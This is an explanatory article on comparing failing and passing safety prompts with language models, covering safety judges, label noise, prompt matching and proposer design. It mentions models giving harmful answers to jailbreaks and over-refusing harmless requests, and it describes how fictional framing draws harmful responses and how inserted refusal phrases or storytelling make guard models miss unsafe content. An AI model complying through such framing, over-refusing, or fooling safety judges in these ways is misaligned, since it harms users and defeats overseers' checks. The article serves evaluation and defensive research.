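# Using language models to describe what separates failing from passing safety prompts

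## What the method takes in and what it returns

Companies that build language models test them with requests the models should refuse, or at least handle carefully, and count how often the answers are harmful. The tests divide the prompts into those that drew a harmful answer and those that did not. Since 2022, researchers have been developing a way to compare two groups of text using a second language model. That model reads samples from both groups and describes in plain English how they seem to differ. A further step checks each description against many individual prompts. The method returns a short list of phrases, such as "presents the request as fiction", each with a figure for how much more often it is true of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

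### Failing and passing prompts

A safety prompt is an input that tests whether a language model, called the target model, behaves safely. A simple example is "How do I make a bomb?" *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Its official set contains 12,000 safety prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards that range from violent crime to unqualified medical or legal advice. Some prompts ask directly, while others add a misleading context, such as a claim that the user is an AI-safety researcher and may therefore have the answer.

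The target model responds to each prompt, and a judge labels the response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a written rule, a person or another model. AILuminate uses several language models together as the judge and checks them against human ratings of a small share of responses. A prompt is called failing if the response is labeled unsafe and passing if it is labeled safe. These terms describe how the target model did, so a vile request that the model refuses is a passing prompt, and the same request may be a failing prompt for another model.

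Responses do not always divide cleanly into passes and failures. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested ten models in twelve Indic languages, labeled 50.5% of its 60,000 responses safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Sorting these into two groups requires deciding where the ambiguous responses go. It also requires checking what each refusal was responding to, because refusing a harmful request is a pass, while refusing a harmless one is a failure called over-refusal. Over-refusal needs its own failing and passing groups, since a single description is unlikely to fit both the prompts that drew harmful responses and the prompts that the model wrongly refused. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports the two separately for Claude Opus 5, with one rate for harmless responses to harmful requests and another for refusals of benign ones.

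### What a failure rate leaves out

The usual summary of a safety test is a single percentage, which can hide where a model fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview provides an example. According to an online summary of the card, *Section 8*, the model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, against 99.27% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Almost the whole gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5% of the time.

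A single score on a mathematics test also hides differences between topics, because it averages them. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 75.1% of the problems on combinations and arrangements in the MATH benchmark, but only 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that call for trigonometry.

The standard remedy is to break the results down by category, which works as long as someone thought of the right category beforehand. The drugs category was new in the Mythos Preview evaluation, and without it the results would not have shown that weakness separately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, also assigns every prompt to a harm category and reports safety by category and by type of intent. These breakdowns cover what the user wants and why, but a model might also fail because of how the user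 asks, and the same way of asking can appear in every category. MLCommons encouraged its prompt suppliers to record features such as tense and rhetorical style but did not require it, so a breakdown by those features depends on what the suppliers happened to record.

### The task

In an invented example, a developer sends 2,000 harmful requests to a chatbot, and the judge labels 400 of the responses unsafe and 1,600 safe, a failure rate of 20%. The developer wants to know what the failing prompts have in common that the passing prompts mostly lack. One possible answer is that they present the request as fiction, by asking for a scene in which a character explains how to do the harmful thing.

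Given a failing group and a passing group, the general task is to find a description that is true more often of the failing group. Nobody supplies the description in advance.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an everyday example of the problem. A doctor has one set of reports from patients who took drug A and another from patients who took drug B, and wants to know how the side effects differ.

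A description is a natural-language statement that is true or false of a single text. "Mentions feelings of paranoia" is a description because a reader can check it against any one text. "Is more likely to include slang" compares groups of texts, so it would have to be reworded as "includes slang" to qualify. Papers also call descriptions hypotheses, predicates or discoveries.

The proposer is the language model that reads samples from both groups and writes candidate descriptions. In the clinic example, it corresponds to the doctor who skims twenty reports from each stack and writes down some hunches. Some of the hunches will be wrong because twenty reports is a small sample.

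The method also uses a verifier, a model that decides whether a description holds for a given text. Some papers call it a validator or scorer. It reads one text at a time, without being told which group the text came from, and answers a single question, such as "Does this patient mention feelings of paranoia?"

Validity is the number that the clerk's answers add up to. If 30 of 100 patients on drug A mention paranoia and 10 of 100 on drug B do, the validity of the description is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. For safety prompts, write $F$ for the failing group, $P$ for the passing group, and $T(h,x)$ for the answer to whether description $h$ holds for prompt $x$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

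$$V(h) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} T(h,x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} T(h,x).$$

A validity of 1 means the description fits every failing prompt and no passing prompt, while 0 means it is equally common in both groups. The 2023 paper also allows values of $T$ between 0 and 1, for texts that people are unsure about.

Suppose that "presents the request as fiction" fits 120 of the 400 failing prompts and 240 of the 1,600 passing ones. Its validity is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. Twice as many fiction prompts passed as failed only because the passing group is four times as large. A third of the fiction prompts failed (120 of 360), compared with about 17% of the others (280 of 1,640).

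The same counts give two further measures. Coverage is the share of all failing prompts that fit the description, here 30%, which leaves 280 failures without a description. The error ratio is the number of failing prompts that fit the description divided by the number of passing prompts that fit it, here 120/240, or 0.5. For all 2,000 prompts, the ratio of failing to passing is 0.25.

The last term is the goal, a sentence that specifies for the proposer which kind of difference the user wants. A description can have high validity without being useful. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who compares high-scoring and low-scoring student essays to learn about writing style. "Achieves higher scores" has perfect validity by definition but is worthless. "Argues for abortion" might be valid, but it isn't about style. "Writes in first person" is the kind of answer this user wants. In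 the invented safety test, a developer who already has a table of failures by subject might give the goal as "how the wording and framing of the requests differ, leaving their subject aside".

### One pass through the pipeline

The work goes in four steps: label, propose, verify, accept.

First the developer runs the 2,000 requests through the target model, and the judge labels each response. Every later step takes these labels as given, including any mistakes. The labels also depend on the judge's rules, which matter a good deal for the description "presents the request as fiction". The AILuminate guidelines, for example, permit a character in a story to say things that a chatbot must not say in conversation, so a fictional bank robber may urge his accomplice to go through with the robbery. A judge with that rule would pass some stories that a stricter judge would fail. Switching between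 these judges would change the 400, the 1,600 and the validity of the description, even if the target model's responses stayed the same.

In the second step, the proposer receives a sample of failing prompts, a sample of passing prompts and the goal, and returns a list of candidates. Besides the one about fiction, the list might contain "gives a professional reason for asking" and "asks for numbered steps". At this point, the candidates are guesses from a small sample.

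The verifier then checks each candidate against a large number of individual prompts, answering yes or no for each prompt. Three candidates and 2,000 prompts make 6,000 separate questions, which would be tedious to answer by hand. The answers determine each candidate's validity.

Finally, the developer decides which candidates to keep. The difference between failing and passing prompts has to be large enough that chance is a poor explanation for it. Ideally, the developer measures it on held-out prompts, which are labelled prompts that the proposer never saw, because a description written to fit particular examples will tend to fit them even if it doesn't fit other prompts. The method returns the surviving descriptions and their scores. These show what is associated with failure, but validity cannot establish whether the fictional framing makes the target model fail or tends to accompany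 something else that does.

### Where the task comes from

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, set out the task under the name "learning a natural language hypothesis". Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, all at Berkeley, treated it as an ordinary machine-learning problem with an unusual kind of answer. A learning algorithm normally searches for the numerical parameters that best separate two classes; theirs searched for a sentence. Their version compared texts in pairs. Draw $x_1$ at random from one group and $x_0$ from the other, and let $h(x_1,x_0)$ be 1 if people would say that the description fits $x_1$ better. The score to maximise is then

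$$CA(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(x_1,x_0)\,],$$

the chance of telling correctly which text came from which group. This is closer to validity than it looks. When a description is a plain yes or no for each text and a tie counts as half, the algebra gives $CA = (1+V)/2$. The fiction description, with its validity of 0.15, would pick the failing prompt out of a random pair 57.5% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%.

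An early result shows why a readable answer is useful. Several research groups had been using a well-known dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The 2022 system described the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews and the "objective" class as plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that its makers had collected the sentences this way.

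The 2023 paper added the user's goal and named the task D5, short for "goal driven discovery of differences between text distributions via language descriptions". Both papers worked with general text such as reviews, headlines and speeches, and most published accuracy figures still come from such text. The method needs little change to describe model failures. The 2023 collection of 675 problems already included pairs that separated the inputs a model got right from those it got wrong. Zeng and colleagues later adapted the 2022 method in the same way, comparing questions a language model failed with questions it answered well, using mathematics problems and everyday chatbot conversations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls its version of the task "data diffing". As in the earlier work, a language model marks each document 0 or 1 for a proposed property, and the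 difference between the two datasets determines whether the property counts.

### Word counts, topic models and classifiers

Long before this method, researchers could compare two bodies of text, most simply by listing the words that are much more common in one than in the other. In the invented example, "story" and "character" might come near the top of the list, and the developer would have to guess from them what separates the two groups. Guessing is easy when single words reveal the difference. Zhong and colleagues (2023) looked at the top words from Naive Bayes, a classifier built on word frequencies. "Yo" was enough to identify rap, but biblical scripture was harder to recognize because the genre lies mostly in sentence structure. The worst case was a pair of corpora that differed in both language and topic. The user wanted only the difference in topic but could not specify that goal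 in a word count. The top words were "the" and "die", an English and a German article, because they separate the two groups best.

Topic models group words that tend to occur together and represent each topic as a distribution over words, which a person then has to interpret. They suit differences in subject matter but are a poor fit for fictional framing, because a story about poisoning someone and a blunt question about it share much of their vocabulary.

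A neural classifier trained to tell failing prompts from passing ones may well separate them better than any one-sentence description could. It returns a probability for each prompt, and the basis for that probability is spread across a very large number of weights. Linear regressions and small decision trees are easier to read, but they work on features that somebody has already defined. A decision tree could use "presents the request as fiction" only if someone had thought to record that feature for all 2,000 prompts, and then the developer would hardly need the method.

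The older tools keep some advantages. A word count is unambiguous and needs no second model to interpret it, whereas two readers can disagree about whether a prompt "presents the request as fiction". A simple rule can also be more accurate for surface features. The 2022 system correctly reported that spam contained more hyperlinks than ordinary text messages, but Zhong and colleagues concede that their verifier was less reliable than a rule-based check at deciding whether a given message contained a link.

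## Sorting the prompts and choosing which ones the proposer reads

In the invented safety test, a judge sorted the prompts into 400 failing and 1,600 passing ones, and the proposer read only a small sample of each group. A mistake at either step can lead to a description that separates the groups but doesn't help explain the target model.

### Three kinds of judge

The cheapest judge is a list of phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent 82 models 2,622 prompts, most of them jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. Their keyword judge looks for 30 phrases typical of refusals and counts a response as harmful if it contains none of them and is at least ten characters long. This costs nothing, so they could run it on all of the roughly 215,000 responses. The judge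 is known to count a response as a refusal if it uses a refusal phrase and then complies, and to count a refusal as compliance if its wording isn't on the list.

Shorter lists have the same problem. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) used only "sorry", "apologize" and "unable" to detect when a model had refused to write a jailbreak template. Some of the templates themselves contained those words, so people had to check the borderline cases by hand.

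A first-token check reads even less. It looks only at the first token (a word or piece of a word) or at the probabilities of the possible first tokens. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, use it because their method tests many small changes to a model's internal activations, and generating a full response after each change would take too long. They say the first token works well in practice as a proxy. But a response can start with a refusal and still be harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that of 19,750 responses labeled as refusals in GR-Train, a dataset for training safety classifiers, 114 were also labeled harmful. A first-token check would probably pass most of the 114. They make up only 0.6% of the responses labeled as refusals, but there is no reason to expect such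 responses to be spread evenly over all kinds of prompts.

A language-model judge reads the whole response, usually together with the request. Helm and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each response gave substantive help with the harmful request, yes or no. On 38,947 responses, this judge and the keyword judge gave different overall failure rates but ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.87). That is reassuring for ranking models, but sorting prompts requires the right label for each response, and judges that rank models similarly can still disagree about many prompts.

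Language-model judges often agree well with human raters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 as its judge. This is a guard model, trained specifically to classify content as safe or unsafe. It matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, while the human raters agreed with each other 89.0% of the time about whether a response complied. But in one control condition on RWKV, an unusual type of model, the failure rate was 32.3% by the judge's labels and far lower by the human raters' labels.

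A judge's accuracy also depends on the question it is given. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tests whether models refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. Its judge agreed almost perfectly with two human reviewers on whether a response helped, deflected or refused, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The scores dropped to 0.56 and 0.50 on whether any harm was involved, because the judge repeatedly reported harm where the reviewers found none. *GuidedBench* (2025) sorts such false alarms in jailbreak tests into types: general advice, a rewording of the question with no useful content, garbled text, and an answer to a question that the model misunderstood.

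For over-refusal, the judge only has to decide whether the model refused, which is easier. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a GPT-4o judge matched a human annotator on 248 of 250 responses. Both disagreements were about whether a refusal was partial or full. That paper counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, which works for calculating a refusal rate but not for sorting prompts into two groups. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) notes that a judge model that also over-refuses may decline to assess a harmless request that sounds harmful, so it uses a phrase list followed by human review instead. The human review is necessary because the list includes "I don't", which many helpful answers contain.

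Changing the judge can move a large share of the prompts from one group to the other. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on 600 responses to jailbreaks. All eight agreed on only 55.5% of them. The two most similar judges agreed on 94.2%, while a keyword judge and a language model with a strict grading prompt agreed on 59.9%.

### When the same prompt sometimes fails

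Even a perfect judge would sometimes give the same prompt different labels, because the target model's response can change from run to run. Models choose their tokens partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each safety prompt with five random seeds at each temperature. At temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token, 5–12% of prompts still flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, 12–24% flipped. The models refused most prompts consistently, and the flips came from a smaller set of borderline prompts.

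The standard remedy is to collect several responses to each prompt, which requires a rule for combining them. If a prompt draws a harmful response 30% of the time and the developer collects five responses, a majority rule labels it failing with a probability of 16%. A rule that counts any harmful response as a failure labels it failing with a probability of 83%. Both rules are defensible, but someone who worries about attackers who can try again would prefer the second. A third rule keeps only the clear cases, for example by calling a prompt failing if at least four of the five responses are harmful and passing if none are. This gives the proposer cleaner examples but discards prompts on which the target model fails only some of the time.

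Sampling more responses per prompt improves the estimate of its failure rate only slowly. With ten responses, the standard error for a true failure rate of 30% is still about 14 percentage points, so a prompt near the cutoff can easily be sorted into the wrong group.

A judge can give the same response a different score when rerun on it. Zhou and colleagues had six of their judges score each response three times, and found that each judge contradicted itself on between 0.5% and 4.8% of responses. Taking a majority vote over repeated scorings reduces this randomness, but not the variation in the target model's responses.

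### What wrong labels do to validity

Suppose that in the invented test, only 360 of the 400 prompts the judge put in the failing group truly failed (90%), and 40 of the 1,600 in the passing group also truly failed (2.5%). The judge then got 80 of the 2,000 labels wrong, which makes it 96% accurate. The measured failure rate is still the true one, 20%, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

They do not cancel out in validity. Let $f$ be the share of truly failing prompts that fit some description and $p$ the share of truly passing prompts that fit it, so that the true validity is $f-p$. Assume the errors are unrelated to the description. This means that a mislabeled prompt is as likely to fit the description as any other prompt with the same true status. Each labeled group is then a mixture of truly failing and truly passing prompts, and

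$$V_{\text{measured}} = (0.9f + 0.1p) - (0.025f + 0.975p) = 0.875\,(f-p).$$

The measured validity is 87.5% of the true one. If the fiction description has a measured validity of 0.15, its true validity is about 0.17. Every description's validity shrinks by the same factor, so on average the descriptions stay in the same order, but the weaker ones become harder to tell from chance.

The factor is the share of true failures in the failing group minus their share in the passing group, so it depends on how often the target model fails as well as on the judge. This judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2.5% of safe ones. If the target model fails on only 2% of the 2,000 prompts, which is close to the overall rate for Claude Mythos Preview, there are 40 harmful responses and 1,960 safe ones. The judge flags 36 of the harmful responses and 49 of the safe ones, so only 42% of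 the 85 prompts in the failing group are true failures. The factor drops from 0.875 to 0.42, and the prompts the proposer reads as failures would mostly be false alarms.

The 85 responses are few enough for the developer to check by hand. Removing the 49 false alarms raises the factor to nearly 1, since the four missed failures have little effect among more than 1,900 passing prompts. A random sample of 85 responses from the whole set would include only about two of the false alarms, so for a target model that rarely fails, human time is much better spent on the failing group.

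### When the judge errs on one style of prompt

The factor of 0.875 holds only if the errors are unrelated to the description, and for some descriptions they clearly aren't. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite responses in several styles and then reran four safety judges on them. The rewriting had almost no effect on human labels. But rewriting the responses as stories raised three of the judges' false-negative rates (the share of unsafe responses they missed) by 0.24, 0.20 and 0.12. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

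Prompts that ask for a scene tend to get stories back, so a judge that misses unsafe stories makes its errors on prompts that fit "presents the request as fiction". Suppose fiction prompts truly make up 120 of the 400 failures and 240 of the 1,600 passes, and the judge's only mistake is missing 24% of the unsafe stories. It then counts 29 failing fiction prompts as passes. Fiction prompts now make up 91 of 371 failures and 269 of 1,629 passes, and the validity falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

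The problem is worse if fiction makes no difference to the target model. Suppose 72 of the 360 fiction prompts truly fail, the same 20% rate as for all other prompts. The same judge's labels would then give the fiction description a validity of −0.045. A proposer that reads these groups could reasonably answer that failing prompts "ask directly, without a story". That would describe the labels correctly, but the difference comes entirely from the judge missing failures in fiction prompts. Collecting more prompts would make this false difference look more certain, and held-out prompts labeled by the same judge would appear to confirm it.

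A judge's errors can also cluster by topic. Zhou and colleagues added fixed sentences before or after responses but left the responses unchanged, so any change of verdict was the judge's error. Most judges' verdicts hardly changed, but one judge changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts after one such addition. The rate was 46% for disinformation and zero for malware, though there were only 17 malware responses. The two most easily misled judges seemed to do best when the harmful content looked like code and worst when it was ordinary prose. With a judge like that, a description such as "asks for persuasive writing" could gain or lose validity because of the judge's errors rather than the target model's behavior.

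Some of these blind spots probably come from the judges' training data. Feng and colleagues found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard models, were labeled "unharmful". A guard model trained on such data can learn that refusal wording means a safe response. When they added refusal phrases to harmful responses, at least one of three phrases reversed a correct verdict on 16–38% of the responses for three guards trained on data with this imbalance, and on 5–6% for two guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collects further evidence that judges get worse on jailbreaks and on responses from unfamiliar models, which is where a developer is likely to use them.

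Fixing the error requires changing what the judge responds to. For the judge with the 19.9% error, a majority vote over three scorings only reduced the error to 18.2%. Telling the same model to ignore tone and grade only the usable harmful content reduced it to 1.7%. A developer can also relabel the groups with a judge of a different design and see which descriptions still hold, or have people label some prompts that fit a description and some that don't. Human labels are the stronger check, because two automatic judges may make the same mistakes.

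### Matching the two groups

Correct labels can still produce an unhelpful comparison. Suppose the invented test contains 200 prompts about drugs, half of which fail, and 1,800 about other subjects, of which 300 fail. The description "names a chemical" fits 80% of the drug prompts and 5% of the others. Within each group, it fits failing and passing prompts equally often, so naming a chemical is unrelated to failure there. Overall, though, it fits 95 of the 400 failing prompts and 155 of the 1,600 passing ones, for a validity of 0.14. That is almost as high as for the fiction description, but only because drug prompts fail more often.

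Matching the prompts by topic of harm removes this effect. The developer takes equal numbers of failing and passing prompts from each topic, which in this example means 100 of each about drugs and 300 of each about everything else. "Names a chemical" now fits 95 of 400 prompts in both groups, so its validity is zero. Matching leaves 1,200 passing prompts unused and prevents the proposer from discovering that drugs are a problem, though a table of failure rates by topic already shows that. The developer could instead keep all the prompts, compute the validity separately for each topic and average the results, but the proposer would still read unmatched samples, and most of its candidates might describe the topic.

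The source of the prompts needs the same treatment. Safety tests often combine several datasets, each written in its own way. If most of the failures come from one dataset, any habit of the people who wrote it will look like a cause of failure. A proposer readily finds such differences. The 2022 system, for example, discovered that a "subjective versus objective" dataset really contrasted film reviews with plot summaries. When Zhong and colleagues ran the system on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the system picked out words like "not" and "never" as typical of the contradictions, a known side effect of how the dataset was made. Neither result comes from safety prompts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of text.

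The closest match keeps the request constant. Kumar and Ahuja pair each successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refused, so neither the topic nor the severity of the request can separate the two groups. But only the failing prompts are rewrites, so if the proposer names any feature common in rewrites, such as greater length, it will have high validity whether or not it contributes to the failures. The passing group therefore also needs rewrites that the model refused.

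A paraphrase family, meaning one request in many wordings, can supply both. If a model fails on six of ten wordings and refuses the other four, the request is the same in all ten and only the wording differs. Families also reveal failures specific to one exact wording, as when a model fails on the published version of a well-known prompt but refuses close paraphrases. However, they exaggerate the amount of data. If the wordings in a family tend to fail together, 40 requests in ten wordings each are closer to 40 pieces of evidence than to 400. Even a perfectly matched difference is still an association, and a developer has to edit the prompts and rerun them to test for a cause.

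### Splitting before anything is proposed

The developer also has to set aside the held-out prompts before the proposer reads anything. The developer should use only the remaining prompts, called the exploration prompts, to choose the goal, train any classifier that selects samples, and do anything else that could influence a description. In the invented test, an even split would leave 200 failing and 800 passing prompts in each half. Splitting within each subject and each source gives both halves a similar mix of subjects and sources.

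A paraphrase family has to go entirely into one half. Otherwise, a description that only captures one memorable request would match nine more copies of it among the held-out prompts and appear to be confirmed. No prompt should be in both halves, either. Helm and colleagues drew two samples for a related purpose, one for choosing a defense against jailbreaks and one for testing it. The first had 9 prompts for each of eleven harm categories, and the second had 50 per category. Because they drew the samples independently, 30 prompts ended up in both. They reran the analysis without those 30 and none of the results changed, but splitting the prompts first would have made the rerun unnecessary.

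If the developer looks at the held-out scores, rewrites the goal and runs the proposer again, the held-out prompts have partly shaped the new descriptions and are a weaker test of them. Holding out prompts is harder when the target model rarely fails, since 36 true failures leave only 18 for each half. In that case it may be better to write more prompts before looking for descriptions.

### Random samples and typical samples

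The simplest way to choose what the proposer reads is to draw prompts at random from each exploration group. Such a sample is fair on average but noisy when it is small. The 2022 system could show only five texts from each group because its proposer, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The fiction description fits 30% of failing prompts and 15% of passing ones. When five prompts are drawn at random from each group, fiction prompts are more common in the failing sample only 58% of the time, tied 26% of the time, and more common in the passing sample 16% of the time. Larger samples and repeated draws both help, and newer models can read far more than five prompts at a time.

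Zhong and colleagues tried to make each small sample more informative. They reasoned that the two groups usually overlap, so even the best description misses some texts in the first group and fits some in the second, and that such texts confuse the proposer. They therefore trained a RoBERTa-Large classifier to predict which group each text came from, and ranked the texts by its confidence. They drew the proposer's samples from the top 5%, the top 20% or all of the ranked texts, the last of which amounts to random sampling. They drew ten random sets at each of these three levels and had the proposer write two candidate descriptions per set, for a total of 60.

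Using all three levels is a sensible hedge, because sampling only the most typical prompts has drawbacks. The classifier ranks prompts highest when they have the features that most easily separate the groups. With unmatched groups, the top 5% might consist entirely of drug prompts, and a less common kind of failure would never reach the proposer. The classifier will also learn the judge's systematic errors and rate the prompts they affect as typical. Scattered labeling errors are less of a concern, since a mislabeled prompt usually resembles the other group and gets a low ranking. Small groups also lead to repetition. The top 5% of 200 failing prompts is ten prompts, so ten sets of five would mostly repeat the same ones.

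It is hard to say how much the selection helps, because the five versions of the system that Zhong and colleagues compared all choose samples the same way. The versions differ in the proposer and in whether they include a verifier. The tests also used general text classification tasks rather than safety prompts.

### Central failures and near misses

Typical samples show the proposer what most failures look like, but not where the failures stop. ProbeLLM, a system for finding weaknesses in language models (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *PROBELLM*), takes this limitation into account when it selects samples. It also writes its own test questions, starting from benchmark questions that the target model got wrong.

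Each new question comes from one of two kinds of search. A "macro" step writes a question on a subject that the search has not yet covered. A "micro" step makes a small change to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. To decide where to go next, ProbeLLM gives each possible next question $v$ that branches off an earlier question $u$ the score

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

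where $N$ is the number of follow-up questions tried from a given point, $E$ is how many of those the target model got wrong, and $\beta$ sets how much weight exploration gets. (Counts of zero are treated as one.) The first term favors places where follow-ups have often led to failures, and the second favors places that the search has hardly tried. A language model writes the questions with the help of web search and a Python interpreter, which it also uses to establish the correct answers.

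ProbeLLM then groups the failures. For each one, a language model describes how the response differs from the correct answer. ProbeLLM combines this description with the question and converts the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Including the description matters because embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group them by subject. A clustering algorithm then groups failures whose embeddings lie close together and treats the outliers as noise.

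For each cluster above a minimum size, the proposer reads two sets of examples. The first contains a few failures (three, for example) from the center of the cluster. The second contains failures from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. Huang and colleagues call this boundary-aware induction. They argue that the description would be vague or inconsistent without the central failures and too broad without the edge failures, and that the proposer could not identify what separates failure from success without the correct answers. They present these reasons as intuition behind the design, not as measured effects. The pairing also partly matches the examples by subject, since the most similar correctly answered question will usually be on the same subject as the failure.

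The tests covered 12 target models and five benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and truthfulness, with 100 search steps per benchmark. The target models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. For four of the models, Huang and colleagues also clustered the failures from the existing benchmarks and compared the results:

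| Target model | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Average size | Clusters, existing benchmarks | Average size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 12.6 | 4 | 60.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 18 | 10.6 | 6 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 13.6 | 2 | 114 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 10.8 | 4 | 30.3 |

ProbeLLM's clusters are smaller and more numerous. A larger number of failures can't fully explain this, since both columns add up to about 240 clustered failures for Llama. The clusters also depend on the search, not only on the target model. ProbeLLM found 6 clusters for Gemini 2.5 Flash when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. The clustering settings matter somewhat too. When Huang and colleagues varied them, pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so under 55–82% of the settings on average, depending on the target model.

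ProbeLLM leaves about a third to a half of a model's failures without a description, which is a lot for someone who wants to explain all of them. Its noise rate, the share of failures outside every cluster, ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two earlier methods did worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the noise rate was 60.9% for AutoDetect and 77.2% for PAIR, compared with 37.0% for ProbeLLM. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR was designed to find successful attacks, not to produce tidy clusters.

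Five annotators, four PhD students and one undergraduate, rated the output. They accepted 93.6% of the reference answers as correct and agreed with the automatic grader every time. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the one that didn't belong 93.3% of the time. They also rated the descriptions on a five-point scale, with averages of 4.27 for faithfulness, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness. The annotators saw each description next to failures from its own cluster, so these high ratings show that the descriptions fit the failures. A description's validity also depends on how often it fits questions that the model answered correctly, which the ratings don't measure.

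The reference answers also introduce label noise. Suppose the other 6.4% were all wrong and each made a correct response look like a failure. If the target model seemed to fail on half the questions, about 13% of those failures would be false. That is an upper limit, but it is slightly more than the 10% in the invented test.

ProbeLLM works only on questions with checkable answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended tasks for future work. None of their figures come from safety prompts. A developer who already has labeled safety prompts could use only the selection step, since it needs just failures, passes and a measure of similarity. The labels would need more care than in ProbeLLM's own tests, because a harmful request has no reference answer. An edge failure and its nearest pass are also likely to be borderline prompts, whose results change from one run to the next. If both prompts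 fail half the time, the difference in their labels is due to chance, and the proposer will be trying to explain a difference that isn't real. Repeated sampling of the target model is therefore most useful for these pairs.

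## How the proposer writes candidate descriptions

The proposer reads the sampled prompts and returns short statements that the verifier can check against one prompt at a time. Without guidance, language models tend to describe a group as a whole or make several claims in one sentence, and much of a proposer's design is meant to prevent this.

### Finishing a sentence

The 2022 system used GPT-3, which continues the text it receives, so Zhong and colleagues wrote the request as an unfinished sentence. The prompt contained five texts from each group and ended with "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3's completion of that sentence was the candidate description.

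Without further restrictions, the proposer typically wrote continuations such as "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical." The verifier would have to check two claims at once, and the second is about group 0 as a whole. Zhong and colleagues therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut off the continuation at the first comma or period, which would leave only "is more positive".

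The comma rule is crude because a comma can also introduce a useful detail. One description from the 2023 system was "has an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech", and the 2022 rule would have kept only "has an informal tone". "Presents the request as fiction, such as a film script" would likewise lose the example that helps the verifier recognize what counts as fiction. The rule also doesn't catch two claims joined by "and".

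Most of the 60 candidates could be poor, since the verifier would rank them all and the system would return only the top five.

### Training on made-up groups

GPT-3 had not been trained specifically for this task, and there was no dataset of pairs of text groups with correct descriptions. Zhong and colleagues built one by starting with the descriptions and then producing texts to fit them.

They began with a pool of ten descriptions of their own. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 five descriptions from the pool and added any new one it wrote, until they had 302. Some were shallow, such as "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence", and others were about opinions or style, such as "supports universal healthcare" and "is written in first person".

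GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description. It could simply repeat the description's words, as in "I love school" for "loves school", so the researchers listed forbidden words for each description by hand. For texts that did not fit a description, they mostly reused texts written for other descriptions. This works for "talks about microwaves", since few other texts mention microwaves. Many texts use the past tense, however, so for "uses past tense" they added a contrasting description, "uses future tense", and used the texts written for it. These additions brought the pool to 352 descriptions, with 15 generated texts for each.

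Three crowdworkers judged whether each text fit its description, and the majority vote decided. When fewer than five texts fit a description, the researchers wrote more. Each of the original 302 descriptions then had at least five texts that fit and five that did not, as the proposer's prompt requires. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the description from these ten texts.

The researchers tested the system on 54 general text classification tasks, none involving safety prompts. With the smaller GPT-3 as proposer and the verifier in place, training raised the number of tasks where one of the top five descriptions had mostly the same meaning as a human-written one from 11 to 22. Memorization doesn't explain the gain, since a control that could only return the 302 training descriptions matched on only 5 tasks.

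### Adding a goal

The 2023 system used instructions instead of this training. Its main proposer was text-davinci-003, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 that Zhong and colleagues could not fine-tune. The prompt contained samples from both groups, the user's goal and a request for a list of descriptions. Besides the question itself, the goal included what the original dataset was, how the two groups came about, who was asking and which property they wanted to understand. The prompt could also include a few example descriptions of the right kind.

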